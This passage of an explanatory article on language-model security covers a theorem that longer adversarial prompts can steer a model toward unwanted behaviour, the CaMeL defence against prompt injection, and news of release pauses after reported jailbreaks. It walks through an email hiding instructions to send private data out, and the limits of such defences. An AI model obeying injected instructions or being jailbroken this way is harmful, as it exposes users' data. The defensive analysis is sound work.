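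Suppose the bad source starts with a weight of 0.1%, and the attacker can write sentences that are twice as likely to come from it as from the good one. Each sentence doubles the odds of the bad source. After ten sentences its weight is about 51%, and after 20 it is 99.9%. If the developer trains the model to make the behaviour a thousand times rarer, so that the starting weight is one in a million, the attacker needs 20 sentences to reach 51%, ten more than before.

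The theorem requires several things to be true:

- The bad source has some weight to begin with, however small.
- The two sources remain distinguishable as the text gets longer, so that further sentences keep shifting the balance.
- The attacker can make the prompt as long as necessary.

Language models usually meet the first condition, since they assign nearly every text at least a tiny probability. The second is harder to check, and nobody has shown that a commercial model behaves like such a mixture. The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding one could take an impractical amount of work.

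The proof doesn't cover filters or restricted actions, because they can block a prompt or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. It is therefore a good argument against relying on training alone, but it doesn't rule out a secure system built around an imperfect model.

### CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is a system of that kind. It assumes that hidden instructions will sometimes deceive a model and restricts what happens next. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise today's email, and one message contains instructions to send private data to a stranger:

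1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch today's messages, summarise them, show the summary.
2. A second model reads the messages and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot open a web address or send anything.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan. It labels every piece of data with its origin and checks those labels against a set of rules before each action.

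The hidden instructions may fool the second model, but the plan contains no step that sends data out, and the second model can't add one. If the user had asked the assistant to reply to a message, the labels would show that the reply address came from a stranger's email, and a rule could require the user's approval.

CaMeL would have stopped both ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in a case like this, however the attacker worded the email or encoded the data. Within its scope, it therefore comes close to fixing the whole class of prompt injections that take over an assistant's actions. Its labels work much like taint tracking in processors.

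With CaMeL, a deceived model can still write a false summary, and the rules protect only against what their author thought to forbid. CaMeL also doesn't defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the plan itself may be harmful. Some tasks don't fit the design easily, such as when a user tells the assistant to do whatever an email asks.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out a weakness in the part of CaMeL that runs its plans. CaMeL writes these plans in a restricted version of the programming language Python, which makes it hard to analyse in advance where information can flow. For example, an error can change which steps run next, so private data that causes an error could affect later steps without being copied into them. The paper proposes a simpler language designed for security, with limited loops and explicit conditions.

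### The position in late 2026

Anthropic has published more evidence for its filters than most companies, yet it does not consider them good enough for its next models. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay on slowing AI development. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), the pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

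In a separate decision, the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it.

The release pause is compatible with Anthropic's position in June. After US officials acted over the reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the company argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. A filter that leaves an acceptable risk on one model may not do so on a more capable one, because a jailbreak that works equally often can do more damage if the model knows more.

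Holding back a model protects against public misuse in a way no filter can, because people without access cannot jailbreak it. But the pause covers only Anthropic's new models, so an attacker can still use one of the two models that FAR.AI broke for less than $300, if it is capable enough for the purpose.
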